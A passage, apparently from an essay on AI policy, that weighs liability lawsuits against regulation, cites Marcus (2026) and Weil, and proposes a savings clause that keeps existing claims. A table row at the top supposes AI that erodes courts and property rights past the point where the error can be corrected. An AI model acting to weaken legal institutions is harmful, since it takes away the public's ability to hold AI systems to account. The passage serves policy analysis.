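| AI that weakens courts and property rights | Limits while courts can still enforce them | Nobody can correct the mistake later |

Many of these remedies can work together, and damages still matter after a regulator has approved a system. A developer that meets every official requirement may know of a danger the regulator missed, and the prospect of a lawsuit gives it a reason to act. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, Marcus (2026) criticises people who call for liability and then treat it as an argument against regulation. Weil worries about the reverse, that judges might read a new safety law as replacing the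 right to sue. Congress could prevent this by adding a savings clause stating that the law leaves existing claims intact.
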